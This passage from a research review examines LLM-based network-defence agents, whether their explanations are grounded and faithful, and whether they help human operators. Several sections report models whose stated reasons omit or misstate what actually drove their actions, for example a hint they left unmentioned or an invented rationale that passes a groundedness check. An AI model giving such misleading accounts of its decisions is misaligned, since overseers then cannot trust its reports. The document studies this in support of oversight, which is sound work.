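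A team of defenders run by GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547.2 against a range of attackers, compared with −493 for a team of trained KEEP agents. An experiment with the language models took 78 minutes instead of 45 seconds. Against an attacker that concentrates on disrupting critical services, the language models did worse than no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues think the reward partly explains the low scores, because it penalises lost availability and can fail to penalise an attacker who has high privileges but isn't disrupting anything.

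The comparison also puts the language models at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately left the reward out of the prompt, while KEEP had trained on it. Each experiment had only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Orange's *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware* accompanies a broader comparison with PPO that covers several language models, prompting methods, attackers and network layouts.

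Castro and colleagues analyzed 499 reasons from one episode in which OpenAI's o3-mini controlled one defender and KEEP controlled the other four. They converted each reason into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and sorted the lists into four clusters.

| What the reasons are about | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious has happened, so set decoys or analyse hosts as a precaution | 202 |
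| Suspicious connections keep appearing, or another defender has reported an attack | 103 |
| An earlier decoy or analysis failed, so find out why | 93 |
| A decoy is still being set up, so analyse the host to check on it | 101 |

A developer could learn a lot from a record like this, which a trained policy can't produce. For example, 194 of the 499 reasons (39%) are about the defender's own failed or unfinished actions, so the developer could see at once that something was wrong with how the defender handled delays.

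The individual reasons are less reliable. For example, 101 of them are about checking that unfinished decoys work, and they accompany orders that the simulator discarded. The prompt didn't offer Sleep as an option, because the researchers wanted to keep the defender active, so the model had to order something while it waited. That restriction probably did more to cause those 101 orders than any concern about the decoys, although the model gave the decoys as its reason.

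The model may have avoided Restore for a similar reason. The prompt warned that restoring a host disrupts users, and the researchers suspect that this wording led the model to avoid the action. An earlier version of the prompt didn't define Remove, and the language model wrongly assumed that the action disconnected a host. An explanation based on that mistake would have accurately reflected why the model made its choice while misstating what the action would do.

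Some of the stated reasons were wrong. In several cases, the model attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4.

Tholl and colleagues found other influences on a language model's advice that would be unlikely to appear in its explanations. The model they used as a teacher for a trained defender often prioritised hosts with "enterprise" in their names over the operational server, despite explicit instructions. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, the model favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt. They then listed the most important hosts first, which improves the advice but doesn't remove the bias.

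The position of the reason within the reply can matter too, because the reason can influence the action only if the model writes it first. Models such as o3-mini also work through a problem before they write their reply, so the short reason in the reply may summarize that work or may leave out the part that determined the action.

### Language models that only help with training

The systems above need a language model to be available during an attack. Other researchers use one as a teacher during training and then remove it. This avoids the delay of querying the model and the risk of acting on its false statements, but the remaining system can't write explanations.

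Tholl and colleagues used Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, a language model trained on security text, to guide a PPO defender in CAGE 2. At each step, the teacher recommends an action. The software multiplies the policy's probability for every other action by a number $c$ below 1, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the policy gives the recommended action a probability of 0.1 and $c$ is 0.25, the new probability is

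$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25} \approx 0.31$$

The teacher also changes what the policy learns from each batch. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, training minimises

$$L = \sigma L_{\text{PPO}} + (1-\sigma)\big(-\log \pi(a_{\text{teacher}} \mid s)\big)$$

The second part is large when the policy gives the recommended action a low probability. Both $c$ and $\sigma$ rise to 1, and after 64 episodes the teacher no longer has any influence.

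In the best version, the defender started with an average reward of about 55 instead of 25, on a positive scale that isn't comparable with the usual CAGE 2 scores. It reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than plain PPO, and the final policies performed about equally well. The resulting policy is as hard to interpret as one trained without a teacher.

A teacher can make a policy's output more misleading. In one version, the teacher recommended a single action at each step. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, the policy assigned its most likely action a probability of 99.96%, compared with 54.86% for a policy trained without a teacher for 10,000 episodes. The guided policy's entropy was about 0.004, so a system that calls in a human when entropy is high would not have called one in. Yet the policy's confidence came from a language model that had scored only 45.5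 out of 100 when the researchers were choosing a teacher. They reduced the problem by having the teacher spread its recommendation over several actions.

Tholl and colleagues also tested whether a policy uses advice given to it as an extra input. They used another trained policy as the teacher because it took less compute to run. They measured the advice's influence with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the policy's behaviour around one observation. Over 16 checkpoints in two experiments, the advice ranked between 3rd and 82nd of 132 inputs by influence. The recommended action was among the policy's four most probable actions at only two checkpoints.

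In Towhid and colleagues' system, a language model guides the policy's training and continues to give it suggestions after training ends. A display that presented each suggestion as the reason for the policy's action would be wrong whenever the policy had ignored the suggestion.

Martinez and colleagues consult the language model less often. Once every ten batches of training, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives up to 20 recent situations in which the attacker had spread to a new host. It recommends Analyse, Remove or Restore for each host, but never chooses an action itself. If the policy's choice matches the recommendation when the attacker next reaches that host, training increases the policy's reward by up to 0.01.

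Against B-line in CAGE 2, Martinez and colleagues' defender averaged −61.3 after 100,000 steps, about 28 points better than their plain PPO defender. By 300,000 steps it averaged −17.9 and its lead had narrowed to 3.6 points. Part of the improvement may come from a fixed rule rather than the language model. If the language model's latest reply doesn't mention a newly compromised host, the rule gives the policy the full bonus for restoring that host. Martinez and colleagues didn't test the rule without the language model.

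The language model is discarded after training. A developer who kept its recommendations could use them to investigate why the policy learned to favour Restore on certain servers. But those recommendations are about situations in training, so they can't explain why the trained defender restored a particular server during a real attack.

### Comparing the designs

| The language model's job | Example | Who decides | What the language model receives | What its words can explain |
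|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | SENTINEL-RL | A trained policy gives the verdict, and a human approves serious actions | The policy's output and evidence about the case | Why the case looks like an attack |
| Chatbot | Loevenich and colleagues | A trained policy | Questions and facts from knowledge graphs | Attacks and countermeasures in general |
| Planner | CyberOps-Bots | The language model makes the plan, and trained agents carry out much of it | A text summary of each subnet, past attacks and human instructions | The plan, but not a trained agent's choice of machine |
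| Defender | Castro and colleagues | The language model | Alerts and messages as text | Its own choice, if the stated reason is the real one |
| Teacher | Tholl and colleagues; Martinez and colleagues | A trained policy | Situations from training | Nothing during an attack |

When a language model makes more of the decision, its explanation can cover more of that decision. However, this makes the defender slower and, in Castro and colleagues' experiment, much weaker. It also means that the neural network to be explained is much larger.

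A narrator could explain more, without making the decision itself, if it could run experiments on the policy. SENTINEL-RL already has most of what this would need. Vallabhaneni and colleagues run their policy as a separate service that other programs can call, so that they can replace one version with another. If the analyst asked whether the verdict depended on the login with the stolen password, software could delete that login from the subgraph, encode the edited subgraph and rerun the policy. Encoding and rerunning take 0.09 seconds, so ten such experiments would take about a second, much less than the narrator needs to write its account.

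The language model could then report a measurement, such as that the probability of an attack verdict fell from 0.90 to 0.35 without the login. As with any deletion from a graph, the policy may react to the gap itself. The language model could also choose an unhelpful experiment or misstate the result. Showing the two probabilities beside the text would let the analyst catch a misstatement, and running the same experiments in every case would stop the language model from reporting only those that fit its explanation.

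## Are the explanations true to the agent's decision?

An explanation is *grounded* if the evidence given to its writer supports what it states. It is *faithful* if it names what caused the policy to choose its action. For example, one explanation might be that the defender isolated the file server because a stolen password had opened a path to payroll. If the logs show that the password was stolen and the path existed, those facts are grounded. The explanation is faithful only if they made the policy more likely to isolate the server.

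Software can check whether an explanation is grounded by comparing the text with the evidence, without running the policy. A test of faithfulness has to involve the policy's behaviour.

Researchers often use "faithfulness" for two properties. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a common definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *DeepFaith* uses the word for groundedness, the share of a report's claims that the evidence supports.

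### How DeepFaith writes and checks a report

DeepFaith turns the decisions of the DeepStage defender, and DeepXplain's explanations of them, into incident reports. It works in five steps:

1. Software collects an *evidence record*. This holds the probability of each attack stage, the defender's belief state, its action, and DeepXplain's structural, temporal and policy explanations.
2. *Serialisation* turns the record into four text fields, for the stage, the timing, the structure and the action. The important part of the provenance graph becomes a list of linked pairs, such as a program and the file it read.
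3. The prompt combines these fields with an instruction to write a report and avoid unsupported claims. It also gives the probability of the likeliest stage, so that the language model can word uncertain findings cautiously.
4. A language model, LLaMA-2-13B, writes a summary, a timeline and a reason for the action.
5. Software splits the report into single claims and checks each one against the record. If the evidence supports less than 80% of them, the language model writes the report again.

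The score in the last step is

$$F(y, \mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{|\phi(y)|} \sum_{c \in \phi(y)} \mathbf{1}[c \in \psi(\mathcal{E})]$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the set of claims in report $y$, $\psi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of facts in the evidence record, and the term in the sum is 1 if the claim matches a fact and 0 otherwise. The researchers also write down a training objective that rewards a high $F$, but they didn't train the language model on it. They rely on the prompt and the check instead.

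They tested DeepFaith on DeepStage's testbed and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Groundedness | Timeline events with a correct key timestamp | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.72 | – | 120 |
| Language model without grounding | 0.68 | 0.60 | 180 |
| Language model told to reason first | 0.75 | 0.68 | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 0.88 | 130 |

The paper also reports that the share of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08. This restates the groundedness result, because the unsupported share is 1 minus groundedness.

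The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Part removed | Groundedness | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Stage confidence in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Temporal constraints | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Final check | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Structured prompt | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Serialisation | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Faithfulness conditioning | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Rejecting low-scoring reports necessarily raises the average score, but this accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since groundedness is 0.86 even without the check. Well-organized evidence seems to matter more than the size of the language model. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.84 inside DeepFaith, compared with 0.68 for the 13-billion-parameter model without grounding.

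The version in the bottom row still had the final check, yet its average score of 0.79 is below the threshold of 0.8, so some reports must have got through with a failing score. The paper doesn't explain what happens when every rewrite fails.

### An accepted report with a wrong reason

The paper works through one attack, in which the attacker runs a script on Host A, a workstation, to steal passwords from a system file, then uses them to run a program on Host B, a database server. The stage estimator gives lateral movement a probability of 0.78, and the defender isolates Host A's network interface. DeepXplain picks out the chain from the script to the connection between the hosts, and two key times, 10:32:15 and 10:33:02. The researchers then suppose that the report scores 0.83, which is above 0.8, so DeepFaith accepts it.

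A score of 0.83 fits a report in which the evidence supports five claims out of six. A made-up report on this attack might contain these:

1. The attack is probably at the lateral movement stage.
2. A script on Host A read the password file at 10:32:15.
3. The attacker then started a remote-execution program.
4. That program connected to Host B at 10:33:02.
5. The defender isolated Host A.
6. It did so because the attacker had begun copying the database.

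The evidence supports every claim except the last, which is the only one that answers the operator's question about why the defender acted. The score counts every claim equally, so an invented reason lowers it no more than a wrong timestamp does.

Padding a report with correct facts also raises its score. A report with three correct facts and an invented reason scores 0.75, and DeepFaith rejects it. If the language model adds one more correct timestamp, the score rises to 0.8 and the report passes with the invented reason still in it.

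### A perfect score for the wrong cause

Raising the threshold to 1.0 would remove the invented claim, but the reason could still be false because DeepFaith checks claims against the evidence record, which may be wrong about the policy.

The action field is the weak point. It comes from the policy explanation in Phan and Bauschert's DeepXplain, which assigns scores only to unnamed numbers. DeepFaith's configuration lists a "textual rationale" made from this explanation, but the paper doesn't explain how the numbers become text. In the example attack, the field contains a rationale recommending isolation, which mostly repeats the action.

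Suppose the policy isolated Host A because of its backup traffic, but the record lists the remote-execution program as the cause. If the report's sixth claim now gives the same cause, all six claims match the record and the report scores 1.0. Yet removing the program from the graph lowers the probability of isolation only from 0.80 to 0.78, while removing the backup traffic instead lowers it to 0.20. An operator who knows that the program was part of a planned security test might reconnect Host A and expect no more trouble, but the defender would isolate it again at the next backup.

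The same problem affects the most relevant figure in the paper's analysis of errors in 200 reports. DeepFaith had the lowest rate of incorrect action rationales, at 7.5%. The researchers count a rationale as incorrect if it doesn't match the action field, so the figure measures copying errors. The researchers didn't compare the rationales with what the policy does when the evidence changes.

### Why do templates score only 0.72?

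A template copies the most likely stage, the timestamps and the action from the evidence record into fixed sentences. Nearly every claim should therefore match the record, so groundedness should be close to 1.

The low score is more puzzling given the error analysis, which defines a hallucinated event as a claim that matches no fact in the record. Unsupported claims are defined the same way, yet the templates have a hallucination rate of 5.2% and an unsupported share of 28%. Counting reports instead of claims wouldn't explain the difference, because if 28% of claims are unsupported on average, at least 28% of reports must contain an unsupported claim.

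The paper states that all the baselines use the same language model, so perhaps the model reworded the templates and added claims. The fixed sentences may also include claims that the record can't support. For example, the summary is meant to give a risk level, but the record has no risk field. Or the matching software might reject correct claims because their wording differs from the record's.

Another possibility is that the score penalises omissions, although the formula doesn't include them. The templates left out critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%. Adding the 5.2% hallucination rate gives 27.7%, which is very close to the unsupported share, though this may be a coincidence.

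Whatever the cause, the metric seems to measure something besides groundedness, and the paper doesn't describe the software that extracts and matches the claims. The gap between 0.72 and 0.92 is therefore poor evidence that DeepFaith's explanations contain fewer invented claims than the templates. The templates actually had a slightly lower rate of hallucinated events, 5.2% against DeepFaith's 6.1%. The improvement over the ungrounded language model is more convincing, because that model's hallucination rate was also much higher, at 21.4%.

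### Does stated reasoning drive a language model's answer?

When a language model chooses the defensive action itself, as in Castro and colleagues' experiments, it explains its own choice rather than that of a separate policy. Its stated reason may still have had little to do with that choice. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer.

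One method is to plant a hint in a question and look at the cases where it changes the answer. In those cases, reasoning that never mentions the hint has left out a cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint for 39.7% to 89.9% of changed answers, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three ways of classifying the same cases in Young's previous study gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

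In Young's study, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. So an operator who reads only the short reason attached to an action could miss an influence that the full working mentions.

In network defence, the names and order of the hosts similarly influenced Tholl and colleagues' teacher model. A developer could test for this by reordering the hosts and checking whether the action changes while the stated reason stays the same.

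Another method is to alter the reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of reasoning, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of corruption differed between the datasets, but when Jia and Mu corrupted only numbers, the rate still rose to 64.5% on hard arithmetic. The written steps seem to matter more when the model finds the task difficult. If the same holds for alerts, the written reasoning may be least informative for routine decisions.

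*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) includes a test closer to a defender's work. An agent running on Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to move a file, and the researchers wrote 114 pairs of logs that differed in whether the file was locked. With its own reasoning, the agent moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two logs in each pair, it moved the file in 39 locked cases and 4 unlocked ones. The agent's action followed the reasoning almost completely, even when the reasoning contradicted the log.

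Qwen3-8B is also the planner in CyberOps-Bots, so the result is weak evidence that the reasoning in the planner's log affects its answers. Peng and colleagues' error rates don't show whether it does. Running the same swap on the planner would help settle this.

Training also affects how closely an agent's actions follow its written reasoning. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before a model chose between two actions in a simulated household. The original model took the action favoured by the wrong rationale in 81.75% of cases, while a version trained to judge actions critically did so in 28.25%. Resisting bad reasoning is valuable in a defender, since an attacker might plant misleading text in a log. But it also means the written reasoning has less control over the action and so reveals less about why the agent chose it.

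Similar reasoning can lead to opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning from runs in which a model reversed its answer to the same question. The texts were 96% as similar to each other as those from runs that gave the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed when its answer did. An operator might find that such reasoning supports isolating a server and leaving it alone equally well.

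A more reliable approach is to make the stated claims part of the calculation. In *MARS* (2026), a language model lists claims about a piece of suspected malware, each with a category and a severity, and fixed rules compute the threat score from those fields. Anyone can replay the calculation and see which claims produced the score. The method doesn't reveal why the language model made those claims, and they may be wrong.

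### Changing the cited evidence

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the evidence it cites and rerun the decision. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a detector built on GPT-4o. The model labelled messages between industrial controllers as normal or critical, based on a few short fields such as the command type and the time since the last message. In a second call, it cited the fields behind the label.

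Every citation was an exact copy of part of the input, so the explanations were perfectly grounded. The faithfulness tests gave lower and more varied results.

| Test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Label stays the same when only the cited fields remain | 95.64% |
| Label changes when the cited fields are removed, all messages | 73.15% |
| The same, messages labelled critical | 95.27% |
| The same, messages labelled normal | 44.19% |
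| Label changes after the single edit that GPT-4o proposed | 23.43% |

Alarms usually depended on the cited fields, but more than half of the messages labelled normal kept that label without them. A message may be normal because nothing in it is suspicious, in which case no particular field is the reason. The last row also matters to an operator who asks what would change the choice, because GPT-4o's own answer to that question was wrong about three times in four.

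Kong and colleagues report no comparison test in which they removed fields the explanation didn't cite. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows why this matters. Its researchers disrupted a language model's reasoning and found that many decisions changed simply because the format had changed. They then used neutral filler in place of the reasoning as a control, and found that the content had a real but modest effect.

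*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol for testing explanations of decisions on money-laundering alerts. It removes a critical piece of cited evidence and checks whether the decision and the rationale change as expected. It also makes irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, and checks whether the decision stays the same. For a network-defense agent, an irrelevant change could be renaming a harmless file.

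*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests are unreliable for language models, because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and artificial inputs may trigger unusual behaviour. The paper concedes that an answer that stays the same when its supposed cause is removed can be a sign of an unfaithful explanation. In network defence, replaying the attack without the event cited in the explanation avoids the artificial inputs.

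### Predicting what the model will do next

Prediction offers another test. If an explanation names the real cause of a decision, a reader should be able to use it to predict decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this by

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

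where the two accuracies are the reader's, with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so they have removed 30% of the reader's errors.

The readers were five language models. They received another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted that model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. Across 18 models, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the readers' errors. But after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five readers made the wrong prediction.

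Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Readers still did better with a model's own explanation, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, and other models' explanations removed 31.7%. In every family, other models' explanations achieved at least 88% of the gain from a model's own explanations.

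A narrator such as SENTINEL-RL's is also separate from the agent whose decisions it explains. Its explanations can therefore do fairly well on a prediction test by describing the task sensibly, even if they contain no information about what caused a particular decision. A fair test would compare the narrator with a language model that receives the same alert and action but none of the evidence about the policy.

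Fluent writing can also make an explanation less useful for prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a method that finds which sentence in a passage most influenced a model's answer. A template that quoted this sentence raised a reader's prediction accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently, accuracy rose by only 1.7 to 2.4 points. The reader was again a language model and the task was reading comprehension, but the result is another reason not to dismiss templates because of their DeepFaith score.

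### Explaining another agent's policy

A few researchers have tested language models that explain a separate agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. They then give a language model the path through the tree that leads to the current action, and the model describes that path in words.

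The main tests used a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the true strategy behind every move. One policy explored every room before clearing any rubble. When exploring and rescuing would both lead to the same move, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly in 90% of 20 cases when given the tree's path. It was never right when given a list of past states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour. Without the path, it defaulted to the sensible strategy, which was to rescue people as soon as possible.

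A narrator could make the same mistake about a defender such as Cardiffuni's, whose Remove actions were almost all useless. A language model given the action and a list of alerts would probably explain each Remove as an attempt to clear an intrusion, which sounds sensible but would nearly always be false.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on past states and actions. This suggests that the explanations based on past states and actions were worse than no explanation. The participants couldn't reliably detect false statements in the explanations, so developers shouldn't count on operators to catch them.

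These results show that a language model can describe a policy usefully when it has a readable model of that policy, but they don't show that the method would work on a neural network defending a computer network. There, the tree might reproduce the agent's actions through a different decision process. The researchers note that explanations of this kind are not guaranteed to match how the agent actually makes decisions.

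Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained language models to explain agents' policies. Human and language-model evaluators predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those written by models trained in other ways. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, used language models to answer questions about a trained water-tank controller by running explanation tools on it. This resembles the narrator suggested earlier, which runs experiments on a defender's policy. The language models usually chose the right tool, but the team evaluated the explanations only qualitatively.

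### Has any defender passed?

None of the trained defenders described so far has passed either test for the written reasons behind its actions. DeepFaith measures groundedness, and the critic in Vallabhaneni and colleagues' SENTINEL-RL checks only whether a reason cites enough evidence. DeepXplain underwent a removal test, but it produces no written reasons.

There is no better evidence that explanations are true to the agent's decision when a language model makes that decision. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Castro and colleagues tested whether changing the evidence behind a stated reason would change the action. The security result that comes closest to showing this kind of faithfulness is Kong and colleagues' for critical messages, but it concerns a detector that takes no defensive action.

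Castro and colleagues' system would be easy to test. The language model receives one self-contained prompt at each step, so a developer could delete the alert cited in the model's reason and send the prompt again. The model's output varies at the setting the researchers used, so the developer would have to run the original and edited prompts many times and compare how often the model chooses each action. As a control, the developer could delete an alert that isn't mentioned in the reason.

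A prediction test for a defender needs more carefully chosen cases because a high overall score can hide failures on rare actions, as it can with decision-tree copies. Mayne and colleagues required a mix of correct outcomes among their comparison cases. For a defender, the test should include enough steps where the defender isolated or restored a machine, each paired with a similar step where it didn't.

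## Do explanations help the human operator?

A faithful explanation is useful to an operator only if it leads to better decisions. It should help them accept the defender's good recommendations and reject its bad ones, quickly and without tiring them. Researchers call accepting bad recommendations *over-reliance* and rejecting good ones *under-reliance*. An operator's trust is justified when it rises and falls with the quality of the recommendations.

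Counting correct decisions isn't enough to measure whether explanations help the operator. In a made-up example, a defending agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Who decides | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
| Operator with explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
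| Nobody, so every action goes ahead | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

The explanations raise the score from 78 to 80, but the operator now approves 16 wrong actions instead of 10, and the score is no better than without an operator. If every wrong isolation stops an office from working, the organisation may prefer the operator without explanations. A study of explanations therefore has to include wrong recommendations and count approvals and refusals separately.

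### Which systems have faced real operators?

No such study has tested any of the trained defenders described so far. The evaluations of SENTINEL-RL, DeepFaith, CyberOps-Bots and Loevenich and colleagues' chatbot relied on timings, automatic scores and error counts. Wang and colleagues came closer by comparing DefenGraph's advice with human defenders' tickets, but they didn't test whether the advice improved anyone's decisions. *PROVEX*, which explains intrusion detections to analysts, leaves user studies for future work.

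*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues) describes an experiment in which a defence agent worked alongside people at a NATO exercise in Tallinn in 2022. Six teams each had to meet objectives, such as monitoring a simulated power grid, while stopping the others from meeting theirs. Three teams, chosen at random, received a prototype agent. With three teams in each group, only a very large effect could be distinguished from ordinary differences between teams. The experiment also compared teams with and without an agent, so it can't isolate the value of explanations.

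### Explained alerts

The most direct evidence comes from alert triage, where an analyst decides whether an alert is a real attack. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person classified 16 alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. An AI recommendation came with each alert, along with one of these explanations:

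- a bar showing the AI's confidence
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, such as that the alert would have had lower priority if its source address weren't on a list of known threats, sometimes with sliders for trying other values
- a hybrid, with a confidence bar and a rationale that the user could open.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed decision after reading |
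|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The counterfactual and hybrid styles led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two. The 4-point gap between counterfactual and hybrid was not significant and amounts to about four decisions out of 96. Counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written rationales and were the most tiring.

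The result for written rationales is the most relevant to SENTINEL-RL and DeepFaith, because both produce prose. Participants read the rationales quickly, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose.

The study can't show that any of these explanations helps, because no participant worked with the recommendation without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it into a mistake. Rajhans calls the questionnaire's trust score "trust calibration", but a higher score means only that participants trusted the system more. Rajhans also describes the hybrid's 23% in the last column as justified reversals, but the definition includes any change of mind, even from a right answer to a wrong one.

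Another approach is to give people evidence without a recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that picks out the information most relevant to an alert, such as packet counts, then uses SHAP scores to show evidence for and against each type of attack. In a study of 13 people who weren't security analysts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24% when it made all its suggestions at once, but results were mixed when it made them over several rounds. The gain may come from the choice of information, the SHAP evidence or both. The assistant also learned from simulated analysts which information to suggest, so it is unclear how well it would suit real ones.

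Professional analysts already use language models in a similar way. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. (A SOC is a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks.) The analysts mostly asked GPT-4 to interpret commands and other technical records or to improve their writing, and they kept the important judgements for themselves. The researchers recommend that investigation tools prioritise evidence over recommendations. However, GPT-4 lacked information it would have needed to judge a case well, because it had no access to the company's internal systems and the rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The study describes what analysts asked but did not measure whether the answers improved their decisions.

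Analysts' opinions of an explanation are even weaker evidence. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a system called PAIEL that adds network protocol details to a language model's prompt. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and actionable than the baseline's, but they could give the same rating to a convincing explanation of a wrong recommendation.

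### Playing against a learning attacker

Cyber-defence games let researchers measure how people use extra information during an attack. *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025) reported that forecasts of an attacker's moves helped people protect more data. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), a later paper on the same experiment, doesn't support that claim.

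The 80 participants worked in software or IT and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of 40 rounds, they chose one of six parts of a cloud system to protect, while a learning program chose one to attack. All could look up the payoffs and learned the result of each round. Half also had a map with probabilities on its links, calculated from a model of the attacker, but nobody received a recommended move.

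Over the whole game, the forecasts produced no statistically reliable gain in the share of data protected. In the last ten rounds, the group with forecasts protected 1.5 percentage points more of the data, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the forecasts were useless. An effect had to be at least 0.63 standard deviations, which is fairly large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The score also had little room to vary. At most one of the six parts could fall per round, so if they all held equal amounts of data, even the worst possible defender would score 5/6, or 0.83. In the first ten rounds, the attacker moved at random about two-thirds of the time, which left little to forecast. Participants chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

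The forecasts described the attacker, whereas an explanation would describe the defending agent's choice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing operators relevant information will improve their decisions.

Participants in both versions were more likely to protect the same part again after a success than after a failure. Operators might likewise refuse a defender's sound recommendation because the last one was a false alarm. A good explanation would help them judge each case separately, but nobody has tested this.

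Such a test is feasible because people can already play a CAGE scenario. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024) introduces an interactive version and compares human players with a model of human decision-making, which made similar choices. Researchers could add recommendations from a trained defender, including some known to be wrong, such as Cardiffuni's useless Removes. They could randomly assign operators to receive the recommendation alone, with its real explanation, or with a plausible explanation taken from a different policy. If the explanation from the other policy raised approvals as much as the real one, operators would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its information about the policy.

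### When explanations make bad advice more persuasive

Studies outside network defence, several of them summarised by Aref and colleagues, give reason to doubt that explanations will help the operator. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people accept more of an AI's advice without making the human and AI together more accurate than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations don't automatically lead people to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Across a large collection of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly on decision-making tasks.

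The same literature suggests some conditions under which the risk is smaller:

- **The confidence is accurate.** Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that displaying an AI's confidence helped when it matched how often the AI was right, and hurt when it didn't.
- **The person has to think before accepting.** Singh and colleagues note in their paper on ContextBuddy that delaying a recommendation can reduce over-reliance. It can also cause under-reliance, especially among experienced analysts who already distrust AI.
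- **The person can test the explanation.** In Rajhans's study, people spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting the counterfactuals, the longest for any style. With the confidence bar alone, 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details.

Delays and closer inspection both take time, which an operator may not have during an attack.

### Thirty seconds in a water plant

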